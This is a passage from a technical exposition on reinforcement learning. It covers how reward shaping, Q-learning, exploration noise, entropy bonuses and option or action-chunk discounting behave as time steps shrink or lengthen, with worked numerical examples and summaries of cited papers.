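The error grows as steps get shorter. Interest of 1% per step is 10% per second at 10 steps a second and 100% per second at 100 steps a second. An algorithm that reuses stored rewards has the same problem if the engineer changes the discount partway through training, unless it recalculates the stored bonuses.

A mismatch in the other direction can be useful. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) keeps γ in the bonus but uses a smaller discount in the return. The extra reward is then positive at high potentials, so the agent follows the potential more closely. The return's discount starts at 0, where only the next reward and bonus count, and rises in stages to γ. By the last stage the two discounts match, and the best policy is the original one again.

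An engineer could avoid the mismatch by leaving both discounts at 0.99. The proof would still hold, but the agent's horizon would be ten times shorter in seconds, and the bonus would be a worse guide. Müller and Kudenko show that, when potentials are positive, a step earns a negative bonus if it raises the potential by less than (1−γ)Φ(s)/γ. At a potential of 50 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.5. An agent that gains 1 per step earns a bonus of 0.49. If it moves at the same speed with steps ten times shorter, it gains 0.1 per step and the bonus is −0.40, so it gets a penalty for every step in the right direction. Converting both discounts to 0.999 gives a bonus of +0.05 per step, or about 0.5 over ten steps, which is close to the original 0.49.

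### Leaving the discount out of the bonus

Many progress rewards don't include a discount. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the reward at each step is the previous distance to the goal minus the current one, multiplied by a constant β. (The documentation calls β a discount factor, but it only scales the reward.) This equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is −β times the distance to the goal. Reward code written by language models can also lack the discount. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards don't enforce the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

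Using the plain difference is the same as setting the discount in the bonus to 1, so it adds an extra reward of (1−γ)Φ(s′) per step, which is positive when Φ is positive. In the loan comparison, the agent gets the lump sum and never pays interest. This error favours states with high potential. In the last row of the table, it makes a place worth 50 appear to be worth 60. An agent that could earn 55 by staying at potential 0 should stay, but the plain difference makes leaving look better.

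This mistake is usually much milder than keeping an old discount in the bonus. The discounted weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ², … add up to 1, so over an endless run the extra rewards total a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits, which can't exceed the highest potential. If the engineer converts the return's discount correctly, shortening the step hardly changes this average, because each second of behaviour keeps the same weight. But if the bonus keeps a discount of 0.99 while the return uses 0.999, the error is minus nine times the average, and the multiple grows as the step shrinks further.

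Without discounting, γ is 1, so the plain difference is exactly right. Parfenyev (2026), in *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows*, trains agents to cross a moving fluid in the shortest time, using an undiscounted return. Adding a bonus for the plain difference in distance to the target would give every route that reaches it the same total bonus, including routes that first follow a current away from it. The plain difference also suits agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step, and *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses it in that setting. The bonuses add up to the last potential minus the first, so their average per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

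### Actions that last several steps

If one action lasts k basic steps, the bonus for the whole action is

γ^k·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state in which the action ends. This follows from stopping the sum in the proof after k steps. One long action then earns exactly the same discounted bonus as k short ones that follow the same path. It is also the form that options need, since they can run for any number of steps.

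With a single γ instead of γ^k, each long action earns an extra (γ − γ^k)Φ(s′). For γ = 0.99 and k = 10, γ^k is about 0.904, so an action that ends at potential 50 earns about 4.3 too much. The agent would favour a ten-step action over the same ten moves chosen one at a time, even though both take it to the same place in the same time. With negative potentials, it would favour the short moves. *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* applies potentials to an algorithm that builds long actions out of shorter ones, and reports that shaping greatly improves performance when the potentials are good.

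### Distance gained and speed

Rewards for progress and rewards for speed both encourage a robot to head for its goal, but the total from a speed reward given at every step grows as the steps get shorter. Suppose a robot travels 20 metres straight towards a goal at 2 metres a second, which takes 10 seconds. If each step earns the distance gained, the undiscounted total is 20 at any step length, because the sum is the starting distance minus the final one. If each step earns the current speed, the total is 200 at 10 steps a second and 2,000 at 100. Multiplying the speed by δt gives the distance covered in a step, so the total is 20 again.

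*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid locomotion, compares two similar ways of using a tracking reward Φ. One gives the agent the value of Φ at every step, and the other rewards improvement in Φ. The first is a rate reward, so it needs the factor δt, but the second doesn't.

The robot simulators that multiply every reward by δt shrink a distance reward when steps get shorter, just as they shrink a fall penalty. This doesn't harm the objective if the reward is a potential-based bonus with the right discount, because replacing Φ with δt·Φ just gives another potential. But the bonus gets weaker relative to the rate rewards, so the robot may learn more slowly.

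Even a correct conversion would not have stopped the bicycle from circling, because a lap would have had the same positive value at any step length.

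## Deep Q-learning when steps become very short

An agent can fail to learn to maximize its objective even when its reward and discount are converted correctly. Tallec and colleagues found that DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques, often did worse as steps got shorter. This happened even though its objective stayed the same and a faster agent can do everything a slower one can. DDPG trains one neural network to estimate the action-value function Q and a second to output the action with the highest Q. DQN (deep Q-network), its counterpart for tasks with a short list of actions, picks the action with the highest Q directly. Both depend on differences in Q between actions, and these differences vanish as the step length goes to zero.

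### How Q collapses into V

Suppose action A earns 1 point per second more than action B, and the two have the same effect on the state. In Q, the action lasts only one step before the policy takes over, so the Q-values of A and B differ only by what the agent earns in that step. With steps of 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.1, and with steps of 0.001 seconds it is 0.001. A neural network never fits Q exactly. If its estimate for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent picks A this often:

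| Step length | Gap in Q | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.1 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 s | 0.01 | 76% |
| 0.001 s | 0.001 | 53% |

The choice between A and B matters as much as before. An agent that takes B for a whole second loses 1 point at any step length, whether it loses 0.1 on each of ten steps or 0.001 on each of a thousand. Real networks also tend to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so the agent may take B for long stretches instead of switching at random.

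Larger rewards don't solve the problem. With a discount of 0.8 per second, which Tallec and colleagues used, a policy that earns 1 point per second forever has a value of about 4.48. At 0.001 seconds per step, the gap of 0.001 is one part in 4,480 of that value. If the reward is 1 point per step instead, the gap grows to 1 and the value to about 4,480, so the network still has to estimate Q to within one part in 4,480.

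Tallec and colleagues prove the collapse for systems in which the state changes smoothly, at a rate F(s, a) that depends on the state and the action. By definition,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)δt + γ^δt · V(s′)

where s′ is the state after one step. Over a short step the state moves by about F(s, a)δt, so if V is smooth with slope V′, then V(s′) ≈ V(s) + V′(s)F(s, a)δt. The discount γ^δt is about 1 + δt·ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in δt² gives

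Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt · [r(s, a) + V′(s)F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ]

The action appears only inside the brackets, which are multiplied by δt, so Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt), where O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. In the limit as δt goes to zero, Q equals V and contains no information about which action is better.

The proof requires V to be smooth, but in some tasks it isn't. For example, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly may have to rock it back and forth first. The value then jumps at the boundary between states where the motor must rock the pendulum and states where it doesn't have to, and near this boundary even a very brief action can make a large difference.

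### Random actions that average out

Short steps also weaken exploration. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If a cart moves at 1 metre per second and randomly chooses left or right at every step of δt seconds, its typical distance from the start after one second is √δt metres. This is 0.32 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds but only 0.03 metres with steps of 0.001 seconds, because the cart makes a hundred times as many random moves, which mostly cancel out.

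If the best-looking action is to go right and ε is 0.1, the cart goes right at an average of 0.9 metres per second. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as δt shrinks, the path converges to the one the cart would follow if it moved at exactly this average speed. The agent still tries both actions in the states it passes through, so it can in principle compare their effects, but those effects are tiny. It also rarely reaches a state that its usual behaviour would miss.

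The remedy is noise that lasts for a fixed time in seconds. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model from physics, produces a random number z that wanders and gets pulled back towards zero:

dz = −κz dt + σ dB

Here dB is a small random push, σ sets the size of the pushes, and κ sets the strength of the pull. Tallec and colleagues used κ = 7.5, so the noise keeps its direction for roughly 1/7.5 ≈ 0.13 seconds, or about one step at 0.1 seconds per step and 130 steps at 0.001. For continuous actions, the agent adds z to its chosen action, as DDPG did. When choosing from a list of actions, it adds a separate z to each action's estimated advantage and picks the action with the highest total.

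Correlated noise also reduces the earlier conflict with smoothness penalties that depend on how much the action changes per second. With correlated noise, halving the step doubles the penalty instead of quadrupling it.

### From advantage updating to Deep Advantage Updating

Baird described the collapse of Q informally in 1994 and proposed a solution, advantage updating. Since Q − V shrinks in proportion to δt, an algorithm can learn this difference divided by δt:

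A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / δt

This rescaled advantage measures how much better an action is per second. For actions A and B above, the gap in rescaled advantage is 1 at every step length. As δt goes to zero, the rescaled advantage converges to the expression in brackets in the proof. But Baird tested the method only on a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Tallec and colleagues turned the method into an algorithm for neural networks, Deep Advantage Updating.

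One network estimates V and another estimates A, and the algorithm combines them as Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt·A(s, a). This split alone leaves a loose end. Adding 0.01 to V and subtracting 0.01/δt from A gives exactly the same Q, and at 0.001 seconds per step this changes A by 10. The ranking of actions survives, but such large shifts can make learning unstable. The policy's own action must have an advantage of zero, so the algorithm lets the second network output any function Ā and defines

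A(s, a) = Ā(s, a) − Ā(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s.

Training must treat the two networks separately too. In an ordinary update of Q, the factor δt in front of A also appears in A's gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change the network. At 0.001 seconds per step, A would therefore learn about a thousand times more slowly than V. Deep Advantage Updating drops this factor. (Dueling networks, a design from 2015, also split Q into V and an advantage, but they keep the usual scaling, so they don't solve the problem.)

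Each update starts from the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q:

error = V(s) + δt·A(s, a) − [r·δt + γ^δt · V(s′)]

The state barely changes in one step, so the error is of order δt, and the algorithm divides it by δt. It then multiplies the update by a learning rate proportional to δt. If the agent updates once per step and the steps become a hundred times shorter, it makes a hundred times as many updates per second, each a hundredth as large, so the networks change at the same speed in physical time.

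Tallec and colleagues prove that the learning rate can't scale with any power of δt other than the first. If it shrinks faster than δt, the networks' parameters stay at their starting values in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time, even in an example with no rewards, where the correct output is zero everywhere.

The proof assumes that the algorithm learns from one trajectory in order, in a system without random disturbances. With disturbances, the divided error gets noisier as steps shrink. Some optimisers, including RMSProp, which the experiments used, reduce their updates when gradients are noisy. In that case the learning rate should shrink only as √δt.

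### Tests from 50 milliseconds to half a millisecond

Tallec and colleagues compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG on four simulated tasks with continuous actions, and with DQN on Cartpole. They averaged five runs for each setting, plotted progress against physical seconds and scored all agents on the converted return.

| Task | Step lengths | Deep Advantage Updating | DDPG or DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
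| Pendulum | 10 to 0.5 ms | robust | DDPG more variable at short steps |
| Bipedal Walker | 10 to 1 ms | robust | DDPG varied with step length |
| Ant | 50 to 2 ms | robust | DDPG worse at short steps |
| Half-Cheetah | 50 to 2 ms | not clearly robust | DDPG worse at short steps |
| Cartpole | 10 to 0.5 ms | too noisy to judge | DQN too noisy to judge |

The comparison separates learning from the other two effects well. Tallec and colleagues ran one version of DDPG and DQN that converted the discount, the rewards and the learning rates, and another that converted only the discount. Converting only the discount doesn't change the ranking of behaviours as long as the same factor applies to every reward. The second version, whose results are in the table, did slightly better, so a missing conversion didn't cause DDPG's failure. All algorithms also used the same correlated exploration noise,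 which rules out averaged-out exploration as the cause.

The experimental evidence against DQN is much weaker than the evidence against DDPG. Cartpole was the only task with discrete actions, and its results were too noisy to interpret. The proof applies to both algorithms, but these experiments don't show DQN failing.

Half-Cheetah is a simulated runner that can settle into poor habits such as moving on its head or its back. Tallec and colleagues suggest that these separate ways of moving create jumps in the value function, which would violate the smoothness assumption, but they didn't test this. Their setup also depended on the step length, because the algorithms learned from a store of the last million steps. That store covers almost 14 hours of experience at 50 milliseconds per step but only 33 minutes at 2 milliseconds. A store that covers a fixed amount of time would remove this difference,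 but it would need 25 times as much memory for the shortest steps.

### The equations in continuous time

The expression in brackets from the proof also leads to the central equation of continuous-time control. If the policy takes its own action, Q equals V, so the brackets must contain zero. For the best possible policy, no other action can do better, so the largest value of the brackets over all actions is zero. Moving the discount term to the other side gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, on which Doya based continuous-time learning methods in 2000:

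−ln γ · V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + V′(s)F(s, a)]

The equation works like a condition on an investment. The left side is the interest that the value V must earn, at a rate of −ln γ, or about 0.22 per second for a discount of 0.8 per second. The right side is the income r plus the growth in value as the state changes. In the example of a policy that earns 1 point per second forever, V is 4.48, so the interest and the income are both 1 point per second.

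Tallec and colleagues start from an agent that acts in steps and let the steps shrink. Other researchers design their algorithms in continuous time and introduce steps only when they run them, an approach that *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) presents as a response to the sensitivity of Q-learning. A paper by Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou laid the groundwork in 2020. It describes the state with a stochastic differential equation,

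dX = b(X, a) dt + σ(X, a) dW

where b is the average direction of movement and σ is the size of the random disturbances. Their agent chooses actions at random from a policy and earns a bonus for randomness. In the analysis, the state then moves at the average of b over the policy's actions. This is the same averaging that defeats ε-greedy exploration, built into the equations from the start.

Jia and Zhou (2022), in *q-Learning in Continuous Time*, used this model to define a replacement for Q. They call it the q-function, with a small q because it is a rate of change, just as a small f often denotes the derivative of a function F. If the agent holds action a for a time δt and then follows its policy, q is the limit of (Q − V)/δt as δt goes to zero. For a task with no deadline and a one-dimensional state,

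q(x, a) = r(x, a) + b(x, a)V′(x) + ½σ(x, a)²V″(x) + V(x) ln γ

This is the expression in brackets with one new term for the disturbances. A random push over a time δt has a typical size of √δt. Its square is of order δt, so the curvature of the value function, V″, contributes at the same order as the slope. If V curves downwards, as it does when a loss lowers the value more than an equal gain raises it, an action that increases the disturbances has a lower q.

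An agent that doesn't know b or σ can't calculate q from this formula, so Jia and Zhou derived a condition it can check from experience. They add the discounted value of the current state to all the discounted rewards so far, then subtract the discounted total of q. If V and q are correct, the result is a martingale, meaning its expected future level always equals its present level. Their algorithms adjust V and q until the condition holds approximately. The condition also applies to data from other policies, so the agent can learn from old experience, which is one of the main attractions of Q-learning.

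One of Jia and Zhou's algorithms is almost the same as a version of Deep Advantage Updating. The updates differ by a random term that averages zero and comes from sampling the next action. Because of this term, Jia and Zhou expect the older method to be noisier and possibly slower.

Their experiments partly disagree with those of Tallec and colleagues. Jia and Zhou compared q-learning, a policy-gradient method and Q-learning on a simulated investment task in 28 markets, with steps of 1/25, 1/250 and 1/2,500 of a year. Q-learning almost always performed worst, but shortening the step hardly changed any of the results. In one market, Q-learning's risk-adjusted return went from 6.663 to 6.671 and then 6.677, while q-learning's stayed at 6.805. Q-learning failed to converge in five markets with the longest steps but in only three with the middle ones, the opposite of what a collapse at short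 steps would produce. The step size may have mattered so little because the form of the solution was known in advance. The value function and the q-function had just three adjustable parameters each, which leaves much less room for arbitrary errors than a large neural network does.

### Entropy bonuses

The bonus for randomness in these models is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. With two actions, entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. Jia and Zhou add the bonus to the reward inside the integral over time, so both accrue per second. Many algorithms instead add the bonus once per step.

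A reward rate converted to a per-step reward adds the same number of points per second at any step length, but an entropy bonus with a fixed weight α per step adds α × entropy / δt points per second. With α = 0.1 and two equally likely actions, the bonus adds 0.69 points per second when steps last 0.1 seconds and 69 when they last 0.001 seconds.

Action A again earns 1 point per second more than action B. The policy that maximises total reward plus bonus picks A e^(gap/α) times as often as B, where the gap is the difference in their Q-values. The table shows how behaviour differs between a fixed weight α and a weight of α = 1 × δt.

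| Step length | Gap in Q | Picks A, weight fixed at 0.1 | Picks A, weight 1 × δt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.01 s | 0.01 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.001 s | 0.001 | 50% | 73% |

With a fixed weight, the agent ends up choosing almost at random. Network errors of 0.01 lead to much the same behaviour because they prevent the agent from learning its objective. Here, the objective itself favours near-random behaviour, so even an agent that learned perfectly would choose this way. Multiplying the bonus by δt restores the original balance. The policy is then proportional to e^(q/α), which no longer contains the step length, with α now measured per second.

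If the designer converts neither the reward nor the bonus, both grow at the same rate as steps get shorter, so the agent still picks A 73% of the time. Both also outgrow any one-off reward. At 0.001 seconds per step, one second of acting at random earns a bonus of 69, more than a one-off reward of 50 for finishing the task.

### Algorithms and guarantees since 2024

Tang and Zhou (2024), in *Regret of exploratory policy improvement and q-learning*, analysed how fast q-learning and related algorithms converge. *Continuous-time q-Learning for Finite-Horizon Portfolio Choice with Optimal Stopping in Jump-Diffusion Markets* (2026) extends the q-function to an investor who faces sudden price jumps and can stop at any time for a one-off payoff. The investor controls the rate of stopping, which the q-function multiplies by the payoff minus the value of continuing. A one-off reward can therefore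 be included in a quantity measured per second without any conversion by δt.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on each full update multiplying the error by at most γ, the discount per step. With a discount of 0.8 per second, the proof guarantees that the error halves after about 31 updates when steps last 0.1 seconds, but only after about 3,100 when they last 0.001 seconds, so the guarantee becomes useless as δt approaches zero. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) proves convergence and stability bounds that don't deteriorate in this way, for systems that follow a stochastic differential equation.

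*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* reports experiments in which earlier continuous-time methods, including q-learning, generally did worse on control tasks than ordinary algorithms built for fixed steps. The paper attributes this to the martingale conditions, which tie V and q together in one difficult optimisation problem.

A simpler approach is to minimise the squared error of each update, but noise makes this work poorly when steps are short. Over a step of length δt, the predictable change in value is of order δt, while the random change is of order √δt. If both changes have size 1 over one second, the random change is 10 times as large as the predictable one over 0.01 seconds and 100 times as large over 0.0001 seconds. Minimising the squared error then mostly reduces the effect of the noise rather than correcting the values.

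The paper's algorithm, CT-SAC, alternates between learning q for a fixed V and improving V with the new q. It stores the two in a single network as V + q, without the factor δt, so the gap between A and B stays at 1. CT-SAC beat four standard algorithms (SAC, TD3, PPO and TRPO) on simulated robots and a trading task, with 12 runs per method and steps that varied in length within each episode. A continuous-time method can now outperform these standard ones under uneven timing, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of shrinking every step together.

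Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of ranking actions by Q. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) develops the theory for deterministic policies, partly because choosing actions at random often makes training slow and unstable. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), continuous-time methods did much better than a fixed-step algorithm, which the paper attributes to their accounting for what happens between steps. The step length at test time hardly affected how the trained policies performed. Scores were slightly higher with longer steps, but only because the final reward was proportional to the step length, the same mistake that shrinks a fall penalty in robot simulators.

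Long steps also cause errors, because an ordinary algorithm treats the world as a series of jumps from one observation to the next, and this description gets less accurate as the jumps get longer. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025) points out that this discretisation error limits all algorithms derived from the usual equation for Q, including PPO, however much data they have. The PhiBE methods use the same observations to estimate how fast the state moves and how much it fluctuates, then solve a continuous-time equation with these estimates.

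*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this trades off against noise. Its algorithm learns V − q/ln γ in a single network. With a discount of 0.8 per second, this gives a gap of 4.48 between A and B at every step length. Shorter steps still don't guarantee a better policy. The discretisation error shrinks in proportion to δt, but the sampling error grows as 1/√δt because the agent estimates speed by dividing a small, noisy movement by a small time. Minimising a simple sum of the two errors gives a best step length proportional to n^(−1/3) for n recorded steps, so halving the best step length requires eight times as much data. The full bound for the learned policy is more complicated and assumes smooth dynamics and a sufficiently short horizon.

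This trade-off holds for a fixed number of recorded steps, n. The sampling error also falls as 1/√n, so the part that grows as the step δt shrinks is proportional to 1/√(n·δt), where n·δt is the total time the data cover. Halving the step and recording twice as many steps over the same time would keep this part of the error about the same. This is only a rough guide for a real robot, because the bound assumes independent samples, and consecutive moments on a robot are far from independent.

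## Options and the choice between a near and a far goal

When steps are very short, an agent makes many decisions that each hardly matter. Designers can avoid this by giving it longer courses of action to choose from. A delivery robot can decide to go to the lift instead of choosing thousands of motor commands. But the designer has to decide how to discount an action that lasts 100 steps. The standard method applies the discount 100 times, which leaves the objective unchanged. *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model that can apply it once, so that the agent looks further ahead, which can change the goal it should pursue.

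### How the standard model discounts a long action

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard model, in which a course of action is called an option. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might be available only where there is a door. Under its policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so the agent can choose from a single list of long and short options.

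The agent follows an option until it ends, then chooses another. Since options can last different numbers of steps, this is a semi-Markov decision process. Suppose option o starts in state s, lasts k steps and ends in s′. If the agent chooses the best option from then on, the value of o is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · max over o′ of Q(s′, o′)]

This is the Bellman equation for options. E averages over everything random, which can include k. The first k terms are the rewards during the option, and the last term is the value of everything afterwards.

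If an option's duration k is random, the agent has to average γ^k rather than put the average duration into the exponent. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and one option takes 1 or 19 steps with equal probability, while another always takes 10. Both take 10 steps on average, but the first has an average discount of about 0.52 and the second a discount of about 0.35. Abel, Winder and colleagues, in *The Expected-Length Model of Options*, propose a simpler model based on the average duration and prove that it is a biased estimate of the standard one.

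### One route, several packages

Suppose an agent can follow a ten-step route as a single option, or as a three-step option followed by a seven-step one. In the single option, the reward on the sixth step has weight γ⁵. When the route is split, the same reward is the third in the second option, so its weight within that option is γ². The first option contributes another factor of γ³, and γ³ × γ² = γ⁵. The exponents always add up to the number of steps completed before the reward, so grouping the steps differently never changes the return.

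A list of options can still leave out the best behaviour. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent eight options, each taking it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using only these options found an optimal policy in two rounds of calculation, because each round spread accurate values across a whole room. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no option ended, the agent could reach it only if it happened to pass through on its way to a hallway. Adding the four single-step moves let the agent head straight for the goal, and the planner still had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

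An agent can also recover some flexibility by interrupting its options. At each step, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of stopping and choosing again. Sutton and colleagues show that switching whenever stopping is worth more can produce better results than following the original plan.

### Robots that commit to several actions at once

Many robot policies now use action chunking, where the policy outputs a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) treats each chunk of h actions as an option with discount γ^h. If the world is deterministic, the best achievable value is the same for every h, because the robot can work out all its actions in advance. Otherwise, longer chunks reduce the robot's ability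 to react, just as longer steps do.

Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, measured this loss on a simulated robot that had to put three pegs into holes with clearances of 2, 4 and 6 millimetres. Carrying out six actions at a time worked best when the robot's movements had little noise, but two worked better than six when there was more noise. They trained a small network to choose how many actions to carry out, and left the policy that proposed the actions unchanged. This improved the overall success rate by 23% on average compared with always using six. In a related task with a needle and a syringe, the robot learned to look more often while aligning and inserting the parts, and less often while moving through empty space. Zhao and colleagues prove that the choice of chunk length doesn't change the definition of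 the return, so a new objective can't explain these gains.

Chunks also affect learning. *ACCRUE* (2026) points out that if the agent updates its values over H actions at once, information about a reward reaches earlier decisions in about 1/H as many updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) describes another advantage for agents that learn from old data. An ordinary Q-value covers one action followed by the current policy, but the next few actions in the data may have come from an older policy. A Q-function that takes the whole chunk as input avoids this mismatch because it evaluates exactly the actions in the data.

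When the world is unpredictable, replaying recorded actions without looking can lead to different results from those in the data, as *ACSAC* (2026) notes. Suppose a robot in the data turned right because it saw a box slipping. An agent that commits to the same turn in advance will also make it when the box stays put.

Other terms in the reward can still make the objective depend on chunk length. *SEAR* (2026) gives an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, as an example. If the algorithm calculates the bonus from the joint probability of all the actions in a chunk, the best policy depends on the chunk's length. SEAR defines its bonus differently to avoid this.

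### Leaving out the exponent

A programmer might accidentally write γ instead of γ^k in the update for an option that takes k steps. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 by a short route of five single moves or by a long route that one option covers in 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 per step and the reward collected after arrival, the short route is worth about 0.95 and the long route about 0.61. Without the exponent, the update discounts only once for the whole option and values the long route at 0.99, so an agent that learns these values perfectly will choose it.

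*Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a single discount factor is insufficient for models of the brain in which high-level decisions control lower-level ones, because a high-level decision covers more time. It illustrates this with an agent choosing between food and a drug. A language model's reply is one action made of many tokens, so the same question arises of whether one discount factor is enough.

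### One at ten steps or two at a hundred

Harutyunyan and colleagues remove the exponent on purpose. They consider an agent that must choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Suppose it can get 1 after 10 steps or 2 after 100, and either choice ends the task. In the standard model, the far goal is better if

2γ^100 > γ^10, or γ^90 > 1/2, or γ > 0.9923

If both goals are ten times further away, the threshold rises to about 0.9992. Giving the agent one option for each journey doesn't lower it, because the standard model still discounts for every step.

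They argue that this defeats much of the purpose of options. The length of a basic step is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and an agent that can choose between whole journeys should be able to reason in journeys. Their model replaces the single discount γ with three:

- γ_r applies to the rewards inside an option, once per step.
- γ_p applies to everything after the option, once for each step the option lasted.
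- γ_d applies to everything after the option, once per decision.

The value of an option becomes

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γ_r·r₂ + … + γ_r^(k−1)·r_k + γ_d·γ_p^k · max over o′ of Q(s′, o′)]

The standard model has γ_p = γ_r and γ_d = 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the term "time dilation" for cases where γ_p is larger than γ_r. At the extreme, γ_p = 1, and an option's duration has no effect on the value of what follows. If γ_d is then 0.95, the near goal is worth 0.95 and the far goal 1.9, whatever their distances.

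This result assumes that the agent collects the reward after the option ends. If the software gives the reward on the option's last step, γ_r still discounts it. With γ_r = 0.99, the near reward is worth 0.99^9 ≈ 0.91 and the far one 2 × 0.99^99 ≈ 0.74, so the agent should choose the near goal again, even though γ_p is 1.

### Reasons to accept a biased value

Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that the new values are biased relative to the standard model's, but accept this partly because the discount factor used in training often does not reflect what the designer cares about. Designers may want good results over a very long horizon but train with a lower discount factor to make learning easier. With γ = 0.99, discounting over a 100-step option shrinks the value of its outcome by almost two thirds, so the agent may ignore consequences that matter to the designer. A model that depends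 less on basic steps might also let an agent reuse what it learned on a small version of a task in a larger one.

The new model can also make values easier to estimate. Suppose an option always ends at the same doorway, sometimes after 5 steps and sometimes after 10. With γ_p = 0.9, the discounts are 0.59 and 0.35, so the agent needs many runs to estimate the average. With γ_p = 1, both discounts are 1. This removes the noise from random durations, although a discount closer to 1 usually makes estimates noisier.

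They prove a bound on the total error for a fixed policy that chooses among options. The error compares the estimated values with the true values under the single discount γ_r. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than the sum of a variance term and a bias term. The variance term is

[(γ_p^m − γ_p^M)·w + γ_p^m·v] / (1 − γ_d·γ_p^m) × √(log(2|S||O|/δ) / 2n)

and the bias term is

r_max·[(γ_p − γ_r)(γ_p^m + 1) + γ_p(1 − γ_d)] / [(1 − γ_r)²(1 − γ_d·γ_p^m)]

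Here m and M are the shortest and longest durations of any option, |S| and |O| are the numbers of states and options, n is the number of sampled runs used for each estimate, and r_max is the size of the largest reward. The largest difference in value between two end points of the same option is v, and w is the highest discounted value of any option's worst end point.

If each option ends in just one place, v is 0 and only the difference γ_p^m − γ_p^M remains in the first bracket. For durations of 5 to 10 steps, this difference is about 0.24 at γ_p = 0.9, 0.05 at γ_p = 0.99 and 0 at γ_p = 1. But if an option can end in places with very different values, v is large, and raising γ_p can make the estimates noisier. A high γ_p therefore suits options that reliably reach a particular place.

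The bias term is less informative. With γ_r = 0.99, γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.95, it allows an error of 14,000 times the largest reward. The two values can't differ by more than 2,100 times the largest reward at these settings, so the bound is too loose to constrain the error. The actual bias may be much smaller, partly because raising γ_p gives more weight to the future and lowering γ_d gives less, so the two changes can offset each other.

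The bias disappears completely if the discount per decision is

γ_d(s, s′) = P_γr(s′ | s) / P_γp(s′ | s)

where P_γ(s′ | s) is the probability that the option ends in s′, with each possible duration k weighted by γ^k. For an option that always lasts k steps, this ratio is (γ_r/γ_p)^k. If γ_p is 1, it is just γ_r^k, the standard discount. With γ_r = 0.99, the near and far goals then get discounts of 0.904 and 0.366, and the agent chooses the near goal again.

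So removing the bias also removes the extra foresight. Choosing the far goal is a mistake if γ_r reflects how much the designer cares about delay, but it may be what the designer wanted if γ_r is low only to make learning easier.

### Three small experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the noise argument in the four-room grid, where the agent could earn a reward of 10 at a single goal and nothing elsewhere. They made the hallway options take a random move half the time, so that their durations varied a lot. The agent used a limited number of runs to estimate where each option led, then planned with those estimates. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the loss followed the shape of the variance bound at fairly high values of γ_p, while bias dominated at low values. The advantage of a high γ_p faded as the number of runs increased. The test was favourable because every option ended at exactly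 one hallway, which makes v zero, and because there was only one goal, so looking further ahead couldn't lead the agent to the wrong one.

The second experiment, Growing Gridworld, tested the choice between a near reward of 1 and a far reward of 2 in grids of increasing size. The standard agent did worse as the grid grew, but the agent with γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1 did equally well at every size. The score used a discount factor of 1 − 10^(−8) per step, so delay hardly mattered. A standard agent that planned with this discount factor would also have chosen the far goal. The experiment therefore shows that the new model keeps preferring the far goal as distances grow, which is useful to a designer who has already decided that the far goal is better.

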